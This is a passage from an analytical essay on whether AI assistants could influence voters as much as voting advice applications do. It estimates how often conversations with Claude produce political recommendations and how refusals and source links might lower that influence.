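The effect would also be larger if assistants reached the people VAAs miss, as Erikson expects, and many of them were undecided, because each additional undecided user would raise m. But the one American poll on the question suggests the opposite, and Velez and colleagues also expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

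### Where assistants could have less influence

Everybody who finishes a VAA gets a ranking, while most political conversations with an assistant end without a recommendation. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics makes up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, and only 3% of those political conversations end in advice, so about 0.015% of American conversations with Claude produce political advice. Velez and colleagues cite a similar figure from Anthropic, whose own count put requests for a voting recommendation at about 0.01% of conversations in the last week of September 2026.

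A person can have many conversations, so the share of people who ask for a voting recommendation can be higher than the share of conversations that include such a request. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in the eight weeks before an election. If 0.01% of conversations include a request, 100 such users would make 0.8 requests in total, so fewer than 1% of them would ask even if nobody asked twice. Interest rises as an election approaches, but in states with primaries in May the share of political conversations rose by only about 20%. Other assistants may get more such requests, and the count leaves out voters who ask for facts and decide how to vote based on the answer. Still, the estimate suggests that actual recommendations are far from a reach of 13%.

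The missing ranking may also lower m. The effect measured in the British trial came from seeing a ranking. The VAA Bot explained the parties' positions but left users to work out which party matched their views, and it barely changed their preferences.

Refusals reduce r directly, and refusal rates differ so much between companies that a voter's chance of getting advice depends on which assistant she uses. If all companies adopted the strictest rule, recommendations would reach almost no one, but factual answers would reach as many voters as before.

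A VAA presents a self-contained result, whereas AI assistants increasingly send users to other sources. Anthropic tested whether Claude would search the web in response to more than 600 variations of questions about the American midterms, and it advises users to check anything important against official sources. A voter who follows links to other sources may find information that contradicts the recommendation. This would probably lower m, especially where the advice is wrong. However, none of the chatbot trials compared recommendations with and without links, and a list of sources could just as well make a recommendation more convincing to the many users who never open them.
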